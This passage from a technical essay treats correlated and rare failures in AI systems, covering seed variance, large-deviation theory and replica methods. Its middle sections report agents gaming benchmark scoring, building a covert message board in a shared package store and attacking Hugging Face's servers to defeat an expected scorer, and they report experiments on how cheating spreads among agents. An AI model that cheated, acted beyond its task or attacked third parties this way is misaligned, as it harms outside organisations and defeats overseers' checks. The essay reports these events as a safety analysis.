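The copies' error rates vary more on unfamiliar data. Jordan also trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their true error rates had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 percentage points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan could not explain why the spread grows when the test data differ from the training data.

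Language models can show a much larger gap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data. The copies differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

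All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs where simple shortcuts fail, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the test's six main categories, however, so even on unusual data, how much they differ depends on which behaviour is measured.

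*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among these copies, those that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, or valleys, of the training loss. The seed appears to determine which basin a copy ends up in, and the ordinary test score does not show which one it is.

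D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data. They compared models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, using stress tests designed to probe particular behaviours. The results varied with these choices in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Unsuitable training data alone should give every model the same defect, but the defects differed between models, so testing one model would not reveal the defects of another.

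These results come from models that are tiny by current standards. The newer *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained text-generating language models from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, which agrees with the older work on averages. But the copies often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These tests measured general ability and gender bias, so they do not show whether newer models vary as widely as BERT on unusual data, or how much rates of cheating vary.

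Self-averaging also implies that the spread between runs shrinks as systems grow, but some evidence points the other way. The only two accuracy outliers among the 50 PolyPythias runs were both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. Jordan trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small language task and found a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Two outliers and one unstable task are weak evidence of a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that a larger model is more predictable.

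Seed studies are also too small to reliably find rare bad runs. If one training run in ten produced a dangerous model, a study with ten seeds would miss it 35% of the time. If one run in a hundred did, a study with 100 seeds would still miss it 37% of the time. Computing costs kept van der Wal and colleagues from going beyond 410 million parameters, and repeating the training of a leading model a hundred times would cost vastly more.

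### Why copies fail together

Companies run many instances of one model at once. The probability that ten of them all misbehave is the product of their ten small individual probabilities only if the instances are independent. Shared weights can make them dependent even when they never communicate.

Let $\theta$ be the probability that an instance misbehaves, given its weights and its situation. Once both are fixed, separate instances make independent random choices, so $k$ of them all misbehave with probability $\theta^k$. But $\theta$ is itself uncertain, because it depends on how training turned out and on what the instances encounter. If they all have the same weights and face the same situation, the overall probability is

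$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ misbehave})=\mathbb{E}[\theta^k]\ \ge\ (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^k .$$

For $k$ of two or more, the two sides are equal only if $\theta$ does not vary.

Suppose that 1% of training runs produce a model that misbehaves 90% of the time, and the rest produce a model that never does. Before training, the chance that any given instance will misbehave is 0.9%. The chance that ten instances of the same model will all misbehave is $0.01\times0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35%. Treating the instances as independent would give $0.009^{10}$, or about $3.5\times10^{-21}$, which is far too low because all ten share the outcome of a single training run.

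If the rate self-averaged across training runs, this source of correlation would disappear, but the situation would remain a source. The BERT copies show how strong it can be. Each copy mislabelled about 16% of the ordinary test examples. If their errors had been independent, with the same probability on every example, the chance that all 100 copies would mislabel a given example would have been about $10^{-80}$. In fact, all 100 mislabelled 526 of the 9,815 examples, or 5.4%. Some of those examples arguably have wrong labels. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, which was apparently hard for all the copies.

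This is compatible with Jordan's finding of independent errors, which concerns different images. Once we know how hard each image is, a network's mistake on one tells us almost nothing about its mistakes on the others. But a hard image is hard for most copies, so a second copy of a model is a weaker check on the first than their separate error rates suggest.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Communication between agents adds another kind of dependence. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability. Some of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reconstructs the incident from messages and about 1,300 transcripts in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*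 (2026).

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all had access to the same internal store of software packages. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One agent discovered that it could create folders in the store and used a folder's name to ask other agents for help. Others found the message and replied the same way. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

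Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret strings that served as proof of a successful break-in. They didn't just submit the strings, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string obtained improperly. OpenAI had no such check, but the agents spent days on elaborate projects to get past it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

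About 700 agents joined the attack. Participation among agents on the message board was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then rose rapidly to over 90%. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but that they wanted to help the group's research. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single internal OpenAI model. These figures are approximate because METR left much of the analysis to AI agents that it considers unreliable.

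In a group this large, a very unusual action by one agent is enough to start something. If each of 20,000 agents had a chance of only 1 in 10,000 of setting up a message board, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{20{,}000}\approx 86\%.$$

The probability is unknown, but the discovery was not a one-off, since other agents in the same experiment had set up a different message board about five hours earlier.

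### How cheating spreads

It is unclear from the incident alone how much the messages changed each agent's behaviour, because there was no comparison group without the messages. In Vaid's main experiments, which had a comparison group, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

Part of that difference comes from the sentence about acceptance, which only the teams received. A fairer comparison comes from an experiment that changed only the number of accepted cheats in a shared record of teammates' work. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases when the record contained none and in 86% when it contained one.

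Suppose ten such agents work one after another, and each sees the record of those before it. Multiplying the 9% rate ten times gives the chance that all ten cheat if they ignore the record:

$$0.09^{10}\approx 3.5\times10^{-11}.$$

With the record, only the first agent has to cheat unprompted. The others then copy at a rate of 86%:

$$0.09\times0.86^{9}\approx 2.3\%.$$

The result is more than half a billion times as large. It is probably an underestimate, because three accepted cheats raised GPT-4.1's rate further, to 94%.

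Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. A recorded cheat shows an agent how to pass the faulty test, even if the reviewer rejected it.

However, cheating does not always spread. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents where Vaid had planted one agent to cheat, the share of cheaters on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents can also reduce cheating. When a record contained one cheat that the system had not labelled as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

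Correlation also undermines concentration. Suppose each of $n$ agents misbehaves with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two of them is $r$. The variance of the fraction that misbehaves is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac1n+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)r\right].$$

If $r=0$, the variance goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the fraction self-averages. If $r$ stays above zero, the variance approaches $p(1-p)\,r$, and adding more agents does not make the fraction predictable.

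With 1,200 agents and $p=1\%$, the expected number that misbehave is 12, whether or not their behaviour is correlated. If the agents are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.4, so 30 misbehaving agents would be extremely unlikely. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is about 38. No agents might misbehave on most occasions, while more than a hundred could on a few.

Tests of single agents measure $p$ but not the correlation that arises from communication. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluations let agents see one another's graded work.

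## How does large-deviation theory calculate the probability of atypical outcomes?

Large-deviation theory is used to calculate how likely extreme outcomes are in a large system. The mean and variance are not enough for this, even when the system is simple and all its parts are independent, because they describe only ordinary fluctuations. The statistician Harald Cramér obtained the theory's first result in 1938 while studying the distribution of insurance claims. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicists now use the theory to study gases, heat flow and random matrices. In all of these applications, the probability of a departure from typical behaviour shrinks exponentially as the system grows, and the theory gives the exponent.

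### A product of 100 factors

Let $Z$ be the product of $N=100$ independent factors, each of which is 3 or 1/3 with equal probability. A typical sample has about 50 threes and 50 thirds. If the split is exactly even, the factors cancel and $Z$ is 1. With 55 threes and 45 thirds, $Z$ is about 59,000, which is still tiny compared with the mean of $Z$. Each factor has mean 5/3, so the mean of $Z$ is $(5/3)^{100}$, or about $e^{51}$.

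Almost no sample has a $Z$ near this mean. Let $s$ be the share of threes in a sample. As $s$ rises above one half, $Z$ grows exponentially and the probability of drawing a sample with that share falls exponentially. Their product peaks at $s=0.9$, where $Z=3^{80}\approx e^{87.9}$ and the probability is roughly $e^{-36.8}$. The product there is $e^{51.1}$, which is the mean.

Samples with 84 to 96 threes contribute about 97% of the mean. A simulation of a million samples would usually contain none with more than 74 threes, so it would miss more than 99.99% of the mean.

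### The rate function

A quantity $A_N$ satisfies a large-deviation principle if the probability that it lies near a given value $a$ falls exponentially with the size $N$, at a speed that depends only on $a$:

$$\Pr(A_N\approx a)\approx e^{-N I(a)},\qquad I(a)=\lim_{N\to\infty}-\frac1N\ln\Pr(A_N\approx a).$$

The rate function $I$ is zero at the typical outcome and positive for outcomes whose probability vanishes exponentially. It gives the exponent of that decay, whereas a concentration inequality such as McDiarmid's gives only an upper bound on the probability.

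For the share of threes, the rate function follows from counting how many of the $2^N$ equally likely sequences have each share:

$$I(s)=s\ln\frac{s}{1/2}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1/2}.$$

At $s=0.9$ this is 0.368, and multiplying by 100 gives the exponent of 36.8.

The usual shortcut is to replace the true distribution with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. Its exponent, $2N(s-\tfrac12)^2$, is accurate for small deviations. At 60% threes, it is 2.00, and the correct value is 2.01. But at 90% threes it is 32 instead of 36.8, which overestimates the probability by a factor of about 120. With 1,000 factors at the same share, the overestimate grows to a factor of around $10^{21}$.

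The bell curve can also underestimate the probability of a rare event, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose 100 independent waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. The rate function that Burenev and colleagues derive for this case gives an exponent of about 90 for an average wait of three minutes. The bell curve gives an exponent of 200, and therefore a far lower probability.

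### The least unlikely way

Most events of interest include many outcomes. "At least 90 threes", for example, includes 90, 91 and so on up to 100. For a set of outcomes $B$, the principle becomes

$$\Pr(A_N\in B)\approx \exp\!\Big[-N\min_{a\in B} I(a)\Big].$$

Only the smallest value of the rate function matters, because the largest term in a sum of exponentials dominates the sum. If a failure can happen in two ways, with probabilities $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-30}$, the less likely way adds less than 0.005% to the total. So when an unlikely event happens, it usually happens in the most probable way. For example, 89% of samples with at least 90 threes have exactly 90.

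This makes the calculation much simpler, because it replaces a sum over everything that could go wrong with a search for the most likely route. But if the search misses that route, the calculated probability will be too small, possibly by many orders of magnitude.

### From averages to probabilities

Counting sequences works for coin flips but for little else. The general method starts from an average that gives exponentially more weight to outcomes with a large $A_N$. The scaled cumulant generating function records how fast that average grows with the size of the system:

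$$\lambda(k)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{NkA_N}\big].$$

The number $k$ sets the strength of the weighting, and a negative $k$ gives more weight to small values of $A_N$ than to large ones. The slope of $\lambda$ at $k=0$ is the typical value of $A_N$.

For the product, the natural choice is $A_N=(\ln Z)/N$. Then $e^{NkA_N}$ is simply $Z^k$, and because the factors are independent, its average is the average for one factor raised to the power $N$:

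$$\lambda(k)=\ln\frac{3^k+3^{-k}}{2}.$$

Averages like this limit probabilities through Markov's inequality, which holds that a positive quantity can exceed $t$ times its mean with probability at most $1/t$. For positive $k$, $A_N$ is at least $a$ exactly when $Z^k$ is at least $e^{Nka}$, so

$$\Pr(A_N\ge a)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^k]}{e^{Nka}}=e^{-N[ka-\lambda(k)]}.$$

This is true for every positive $k$, so we may pick the one that gives the tightest limit. Doing so leads to the Legendre transform of $\lambda$, or more precisely the Legendre–Fenchel transform:

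$$I(a)=\max_k\,[\,ka-\lambda(k)\,].$$

The formula gives the greatest height by which a line of slope $a$ through the origin exceeds the curve $\lambda(k)$. This maximum is at the $k$ where the slope of $\lambda$ equals $a$. For a sample with 90% threes, $a=0.8\ln 3\approx 0.879$ and the maximum is at $k=1$. Since $\lambda(1)=\ln(5/3)\approx0.511$, the result is $0.879-0.511=0.368$, the same as from counting.

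So far this is only an upper limit. By the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, it also gives the correct exponent if $\lambda$ is finite and differentiable. $A_N$ then satisfies a large-deviation principle whose rate function is the Legendre transform of $\lambda$. The theorem doesn't require independence.

Burenev and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of zeros and ones in which each entry depends on the one before. To apply this to the product, suppose each factor repeats the previous one with probability 75%. The function $\lambda$ is then the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a two-by-two matrix whose entries are the probabilities of repeating and switching, multiplied by exponential weights. The typical share of threes is still 50%, but the exponent for a 90% share drops from 36.8 to 13.2, which makes that share nearly 20 billion times as likely.

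### Exponential tilting

The weights $e^{NkA_N}$ also define a new probability distribution. If $P(x)$ is the original probability of a sample $x$, its tilted probability is

$$P_k(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{NkA_N(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{NkA_N}]}.$$

With $k=1$, tilting weights each sample of the product by its value of $Z$. The factors remain independent, but the chance that any one of them is a three rises from 50% to

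$$\frac{3}{3+1/3}=90\%.$$

Getting exactly 90 threes has a probability of about 1 in $7\times10^{16}$ under the original distribution but is the most likely outcome under the tilted one. In general, tilting with the $k$ at which $\lambda$ has slope $a$ makes $a$ the typical value of $A_N$.

Tilting also explains why the upper limit is usually tight. Rearranging the definition of the tilted distribution $P_k$ gives $P(x)\approx P_k(x)\,e^{-N[kA_N(x)-\lambda(k)]}$. Nearly all samples from $P_k$ have $A_N\approx a$, so the total probability of such samples under the original distribution is about $e^{-N[ka-\lambda(k)]}$.

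The tilted distribution is informative about the event itself, too. Among the rare samples with 90 threes, any handful of factors looks much like a handful of independent draws with a 90% chance of a three. No single factor or block of factors is responsible for the excess. (Training a language model on a reward can tilt the distribution of its answers in the same way, with the reward in place of $A_N$.)

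### Replicas and atypical training sets

The replica method averages powers of a partition function, so it already contains most of a large-deviation calculation. *Role of the Finite Replica Analysis in the Mean-Field Theory* (Obuchi, 2010) briefly derives the connection.

Let $Z$ now be the partition function of a learning problem, which varies from one training set to another, and let $g=(\ln Z)/N$. This is the free energy per weight multiplied by $-\beta$. If $g$ has a rate function $I(g)$ across training sets, then

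$$\mathbb{E}[Z^n]=\mathbb{E}[e^{Nng}]\approx\int e^{N[ng-I(g)]}\,dg\approx e^{N\max_g[ng-I(g)]}.$$

The last step keeps only the largest value of the integrand. Writing $\phi(n)$ for the limit of $\frac1N\ln\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$, we have

$$\phi(n)=\max_g\,[\,ng-I(g)\,],\qquad I(g)=\max_n\,[\,ng-\phi(n)\,].$$

So $\phi$ is the scaled cumulant generating function of $g$, and the number of replicas $n$ plays the part of $k$. (The formula for $I$ assumes that the rate function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere.)

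The ordinary replica method takes $n$ to zero, where the slope of $\phi$ gives the typical free energy and hence the quenched average. At $n=1$, $\phi$ is the annealed average. Keeping $n$ at some other value tilts the distribution of training sets by $Z^n$ and gives the probability of the atypical ones that this favours. The product shows how the number of replicas selects samples:

| Number of replicas $n$ | Share of threes in the samples that dominate $\mathbb{E}[Z^n]$ | Exponent for $N=100$ | Bell-curve exponent |
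|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 36.8 | 32.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 36.8 | 32.0 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.7 | 47.6 |

Obuchi concludes from this relation that the standard method infers typical behaviour by extrapolating from atypical behaviour, because the whole numbers of replicas from which it starts, $n=1,2,\dots$, all correspond to atypical samples.

### What spin glasses taught physicists about tails

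Most of this theory grew out of work on spin glasses. *Large deviations of the free energy in the p-spin glass spherical model* (Pastore, Di Gioacchino and Rotondo, 2019) traces it to early studies of how $\phi$ behaves at finite $n$, which physicists undertook to understand why the simplest replica assumption failed. Van Hemmen and Palmer noticed that $\phi$ must be convex, and Rammal that $\phi(n)/n$ can never decrease as $n$ grows. The replica-symmetric solution often violates these conditions, which shows without a simulation that it is wrong.

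In 1983, Kondor calculated $\phi$ for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model near the critical temperature. *Large Deviations in the Free-Energy of Mean-Field Spin-Glasses* (Parisi and Rizzo, 2007) extended the calculation to all temperatures, giving the exponentially small probability that a sample has a free energy below the typical value. For small deviations $\Delta f$, the rate function grows as $|\Delta f|^{6/5}$, so doubling a small deviation multiplies the rate function by about 2.3, compared with 4 for a bell curve. At zero temperature, the prediction closely matched existing simulations.

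That agreement mattered because Aspelmeier and Moore had made a different assumption about how replica symmetry breaks, and their result implied that these probabilities fall faster than exponentially. Both approaches gave the same typical free energy. A theory can therefore be right about typical samples without determining the probabilities of atypical ones, which have to be established by a separate argument or by simulations of the tail.

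Unusually high free energies behave differently from unusually low ones. *Phase diagram and large deviations in the free-energy of mean-field spin-glasses* (2008) associates positive $n$ with free energies below the typical value and negative $n$ with those above it. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, high free energies are so rare that the exponent in their probability grows faster than $N$. *Universality and Deviations in Disordered Systems* (2009) had to take $n$ to minus infinity instead of zero to calculate this exponent. The review *The mean field theory of spin glasses* (2009) reported rigorous expressions for deviations towards low free energies but only heuristic estimates for deviations towards high ones.

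Pastore and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a spin glass whose atoms interact in groups of three or more. Their explanation is that one unusual variable can be enough to lower the free energy, but raising it requires all the variables to change together. Adding an external magnetic field, however weak, made the exponent on the high side proportional to $N$ again.

### The chance that random labels can be learned

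Obuchi and Kabashima (2009), in *Weight space structure and analysis using a finite replica number*, applied the method to learning. They studied a perceptron whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. It has to reproduce $\alpha N$ labels chosen by coin flips, so there is no rule to discover. If $\alpha$ is below about 0.833, some weight vector nearly always fits all the labels. Above this value, typically none does, and they studied how often a randomly labelled training set can still be fitted.

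Here the partition function $Z$ is the number of weight vectors that fit the training set, and it is zero for typical training sets. As $n$ approaches zero from above, $Z^n$ tends to 1 if at least one vector fits and stays at 0 otherwise. The average of $Z^n$ over training sets therefore tends to the probability that the labels can be learned.

The average of $Z$ gives a simpler estimate. There are $2^N$ weight vectors, and each fits all the labels with probability $2^{-\alpha N}$, so on average $2^{(1-\alpha)N}$ of them fit. Obuchi and Kabashima found that when $\alpha$ is above about 1.245, this average equals the probability of success, up to factors that don't affect the exponent. With 100 weights and 150 examples, the average is $2^{-50}$, or about 1 in $10^{15}$.

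For $\alpha$ between 0.833 and 1.245, the simple estimate is too high. At $\alpha=1$, an average of exactly 1 weight vector fits the training set, but the probability that any vector fits is exponentially small. The rare training sets that can be learned tend to have very many solutions, which raise the average just as samples with 90 threes raise the mean of the product. To test the theory, the researchers checked every weight vector of small perceptrons. For $\alpha=1.5$, they used up to 18 weights and 25.6 million training sets at each size. The extrapolated exponents were reasonably consistent with the predictions at both $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=1.5$.

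### A worst case from a typical-case method

The replica method can even calculate a maximum. Let $\Delta(w)$ be the difference between the generalization error and the training error of a student with weights $w$. If we tilt the distribution of students by $e^{\beta N\Delta(w)}$ and let $\beta$ grow, the students with the largest difference take over:

$$\max_w\Delta(w)=\lim_{\beta\to\infty}\frac{1}{\beta N}\ln\int e^{\beta N\Delta(w)}\,dw .$$

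The integral is a partition function, so the average of its logarithm over training sets is a standard replica problem.

In *Systems that can learn from examples*, Engel and Van den Broeck (1993) used replicas to calculate this maximum over all perceptrons when a teacher perceptron labels the examples. They also calculated the largest generalization error of any perceptron that makes no training errors. They compared their results with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound, a worst-case guarantee from computer science that depends on the largest number of points that the students can label in every possible way.

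The replica method, which physicists use for average-case calculations, gives the worst student that a typical training set allows, but not the worst input for any particular student.

*Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) connected the replica method to a newer guarantee, which uses the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}$. This quantity measures how well a class of models can fit coin-flip labels. If the best perceptron gets a fraction $e$ of these labels wrong, $\mathfrak{R}=1-2e$. The guarantee is that, with high probability, every perceptron's generalization error exceeds its training error by at most $\mathfrak{R}$, plus a correction that vanishes as the training set grows.

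Physicists had long been calculating an equivalent quantity. The ground-state energy $e_{gs}$ is the smallest possible number of errors on random labels, divided by the number of weights, and

$$e_{gs}=\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(1-\mathfrak{R}).$$

Intuitively, overfitting is worst when there is no rule to learn. A student that fits random labels can still only guess the labels of new inputs, so any success in training is overfitting. A perceptron with continuous weights can fit up to two random labels per weight. Below that limit, $\mathfrak{R}=1$ and the guarantee is vacuous.

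Even with more data, the worst case remains far from what ordinary training produces. Abbara and colleagues show that $\mathfrak{R}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so cutting the guarantee tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) proved a formula for the error of several standard training methods in the teacher–student setting in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*. They found that the error of logistic regression, with a well-chosen penalty on large weights, shrinks as $1/\alpha$, so cutting it tenfold takes only ten times as much data.

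### What the exponent leaves out

A rate function omits every factor that grows or shrinks more slowly than exponentially. For the probability of at least 75 threes in the product, the exponent alone gives an estimate of 1 in 480,000, but the true value is 1 in 3.5 million. This factor of seven is negligible compared with $e^{-368}$, but it matters to a developer who needs to know whether a failure will happen every week or every seven weeks.

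The theory also requires a size $N$ that can grow while everything else keeps its form. The product and the perceptron both have one. For wide neural networks, *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) uses the width. But a single trained model with a one-in-a-billion failure does not belong to any obvious sequence of models of increasing size, and an exponent calculated in the limit of infinite size may not be accurate for that model.

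The calculation also requires the probability distribution, and the tail is very sensitive to errors in it. If the chance of a three were 52% instead of 50%, the typical number of threes would rise from 50 to 52, well within the ordinary variation between samples. But the exponent for 90 threes would fall from 36.8 to 33.7, making the event about 23 times as likely. For 900 threes out of 1,000, the same error would make the event more than $10^{13}$ times as likely. The distribution of prompts that users will send to a language model is known much less precisely than this.

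The Legendre transform also gives the wrong rate function for some distributions, because it can only produce convex ones. Burenev and colleagues give an example in which a single coin flip adds either $+1$ or $-1$ to the average of $N$ standard Gaussian variables. The total is almost always near one of these two values. A total near 0 has a true exponent of $N/2$, but because $\lambda$ has a kink at $k=0$, its transform gives an exponent of zero, which wrongly implies that such totals are not exponentially rare. A set of training runs that falls into two separate groups could cause the same problem.

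Heavy tails change the form of the answer. Suppose 100 independent losses each exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for any $x$ above 1. Their mean is 2, but $\mathbb{E}[e^{kX}]$ is infinite for every positive $k$, so there is no finite generating function to transform. The chance that their average exceeds 10 is about 1 in 6,400. With 1,000 losses it is about 1 in 64,000, so making the system ten times larger only makes the event ten times rarer. Heavy tails also change how the event is most likely to happen. With 100 losses, a single loss of about 800 accounts for the whole excess, and the other 99 are ordinary.

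## What has large-deviation theory established about neural networks?

Researchers have mainly applied large-deviation theory in neural networks to the choice of training examples, the random weights of wide networks and the noise in training. The rare events they study are therefore unusual training sets, networks or training runs. Very little of this work concerns unusual inputs to a single trained network.

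### Unusually informative training sets

Labels are often hard to obtain. A chemist can easily list possible alloys, for example, but may need a long simulation to find the properties of each one. In *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019) calculated how much a learner can gain by choosing which examples to label.

Cui and colleagues study a teacher–student perceptron with $N$ weights. The student has a pool of $\alpha N$ random inputs and can get the teacher's labels for $nN$ of them. A good choice of inputs leaves few weight vectors that agree with all the labels. Cui and colleagues therefore rate a subset of inputs by its Gardner volume $v$, defined so that a fraction $v^N$ of all weight vectors reproduces the subset's labels. In this model, a smaller volume goes with a lower generalization error.

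The number of subsets with $nN$ examples and volume $v$ grows as $e^{N\Sigma(n,v)}$. The exponent $\Sigma$, which they call the complexity, peaks at the typical volume $v^*$. A randomly chosen subset then has volume $v$ with probability

$$\Pr(v)\approx e^{-N[\Sigma(n,v^*)-\Sigma(n,v)]},$$

so the drop in complexity is the rate function. No subsets remain beyond the points where the complexity reaches zero. Those points are the smallest and largest volumes that any method of selection can achieve.

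To calculate the complexity, Cui and colleagues tilt the distribution of subsets. If a share $V(S)$ of all weight vectors fits the labels of a subset $S$ with $|S|$ examples, the subset gets the weight

$$V(S)^{\beta}\,e^{\phi|S|}.$$

The parameter $\phi$ controls how many examples the dominant subsets contain, and $\beta$ controls how informative they are. At $\beta=0$, typical subsets dominate. Negative values of $\beta$ give more weight to subsets with small volumes, and positive values to subsets with large volumes. The replica method gives the average logarithm of the total weight, and a Legendre transform converts this average into $\Sigma$.

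A student with 100 weights and a pool of 300 inputs can choose 100 of them in about $4\times10^{81}$ ways. Only a vanishing share of these subsets comes close to the smallest volume, so random selection would almost never find one. But an algorithm that needs little computation can do almost as well as the best possible learner that doesn't know the labels beforehand. Each question can at best halve such a learner's remaining candidates, so $v$ cannot fall below $2^{-n}$. Cui and colleagues designed an algorithm that repeatedly requests labels for the 20 inputs whose labels are most uncertain given the answers so far. In simulations with 2,000 weights and a pool of 6,000 inputs, it stayed close to the halving limit until it had extracted nearly all the information in the pool. The volume for an entire pool shrinks only as $1/\alpha$, so the student needs only about ten more labels per weight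 to match a pool 1,000 times as large.

The theory is least certain at the extremes, where the complexity is close to zero, because the calculation assumes replica symmetry, which could plausibly fail there. Cui and colleagues expect the corrections to be small. They also haven't proved the results rigorously.

The safety concern is that a selection procedure that needs little compute can reliably find training sets that random sampling would never produce in practice. Positive $\beta$ describes a harmful case, in which someone picks correctly labelled examples so that the student learns as little as possible. That student would make many errors on ordinary inputs, so a routine test would reveal the problem. The calculation doesn't cover a student that does well on average but fails badly on a few inputs.

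### Wide networks with random weights

Before training, developers usually set a network's weights at random. If the layers are very wide, the outputs of such a network approximately follow a Gaussian distribution, whose covariance depends on the kernel of the last hidden layer. For a layer of $n$ neurons, the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j(x)\,a_j(x'),$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the activity of neuron $j$ on input $x$. It measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs. As $n$ grows, the kernel concentrates at a fixed value, and large-deviation theory gives the probability that it ends up elsewhere.

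The theory also applies to the outputs, after division by $\sqrt n$. Without this step, an output of any fixed size would keep an ordinary Gaussian probability as the network widened, and nothing would be exponentially rare. For a list $h$ of rescaled outputs on several inputs, the rate function is

$$I(h)=\min_{\kappa}\Big[\tfrac12\,h^{\top}\kappa^{-1}h+J(\kappa)\Big].$$

The first term measures how unlikely the output weights are when the last hidden layer has kernel $\kappa$. The second measures how unlikely that kernel is, and is a sum over layers of Legendre transforms. The minimum corresponds to the most likely combination of kernel and output weights.

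A small network shows why both terms matter. Take one hidden layer of 100 neurons with the common ReLU activation, which passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose there is a single input, scaled so that each neuron receives a standard Gaussian signal. The output then has a standard deviation of about 0.71. An output of 10 corresponds to a rescaled output of $y=10/\sqrt{100}=1$. The rescaled output is an average of 100 independent products, so Cramér's theorem applies:

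$$I(y)=\max_k\Big[ky-\ln\Big(\frac12+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1-k^2}}\Big)\Big].$$

At $y=1$ this gives 0.52, so the exponent for 100 neurons is about 52. The Gaussian approximation gives 100 and underestimates the probability by a factor of more than $10^{20}$. It keeps the kernel at its typical value of 0.5, but in networks that produce such an output, the kernel is usually around 1.34. Unusually strong responses from the hidden neurons account for 15 of the 52 units in the exponent, and unusual output weights account for the other 37.

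Several papers from 2026 prove results of this kind for broad classes of networks. *Functional large deviations for wide deep neural networks with Gaussian initialization*, by Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, covers fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives signals from the whole previous layer. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, by Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli, covers networks that apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Papagiannouli and colleagues add numerical experiments and an account of learning. In all three papers the weights are Gaussian, and probabilities fall exponentially in $n$.

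| Paper | What deviates | What grows with $n$ | Condition on the activation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macci and colleagues | The whole output function on a bounded, closed region of inputs, divided by $\sqrt n$ | Width of the hidden layers | Lipschitz | None |
| Bassetti and colleagues | The covariance in each layer for a fixed set of inputs, and the rescaled output | Number of channels | Lipschitz, with some leeway | None |
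| Papagiannouli and colleagues | The kernel in each layer for a fixed set of inputs, and the rescaled output | Width of the hidden layers | Lipschitz | Random and Bayesian networks with one hidden layer |

ReLU is Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Earlier theorems about a network's whole output function excluded ReLU, and an earlier theorem that allowed ReLU covered the output at only finitely many inputs.

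The extension to whole functions makes the theory more relevant to safety because it covers the largest output anywhere in a region of inputs. This maximum varies continuously with the output function, so the theorem of Macci and colleagues also gives an exponent for how rarely a random network produces an extreme output on even one input in the region. But these networks are untrained, and "extreme" means larger than usual by a factor of order $\sqrt n$, or about 100 for a layer of 10,000 neurons. A language model can give a dangerous answer without producing any unusually large number.

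To test the theory, Papagiannouli and colleagues sampled 10 million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256 neurons. As the width increased, the measured rates of decay approached the predicted rate function. A sample of this size can't show events much rarer than one in 10 million, so the comparison covers only values of the rate function below about 0.5 for 32 neurons and below about 0.06 for 256. The widest networks, which are closest to the theoretical limit, therefore test the theory only for the mildest deviations.

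### What changes after conditioning on data

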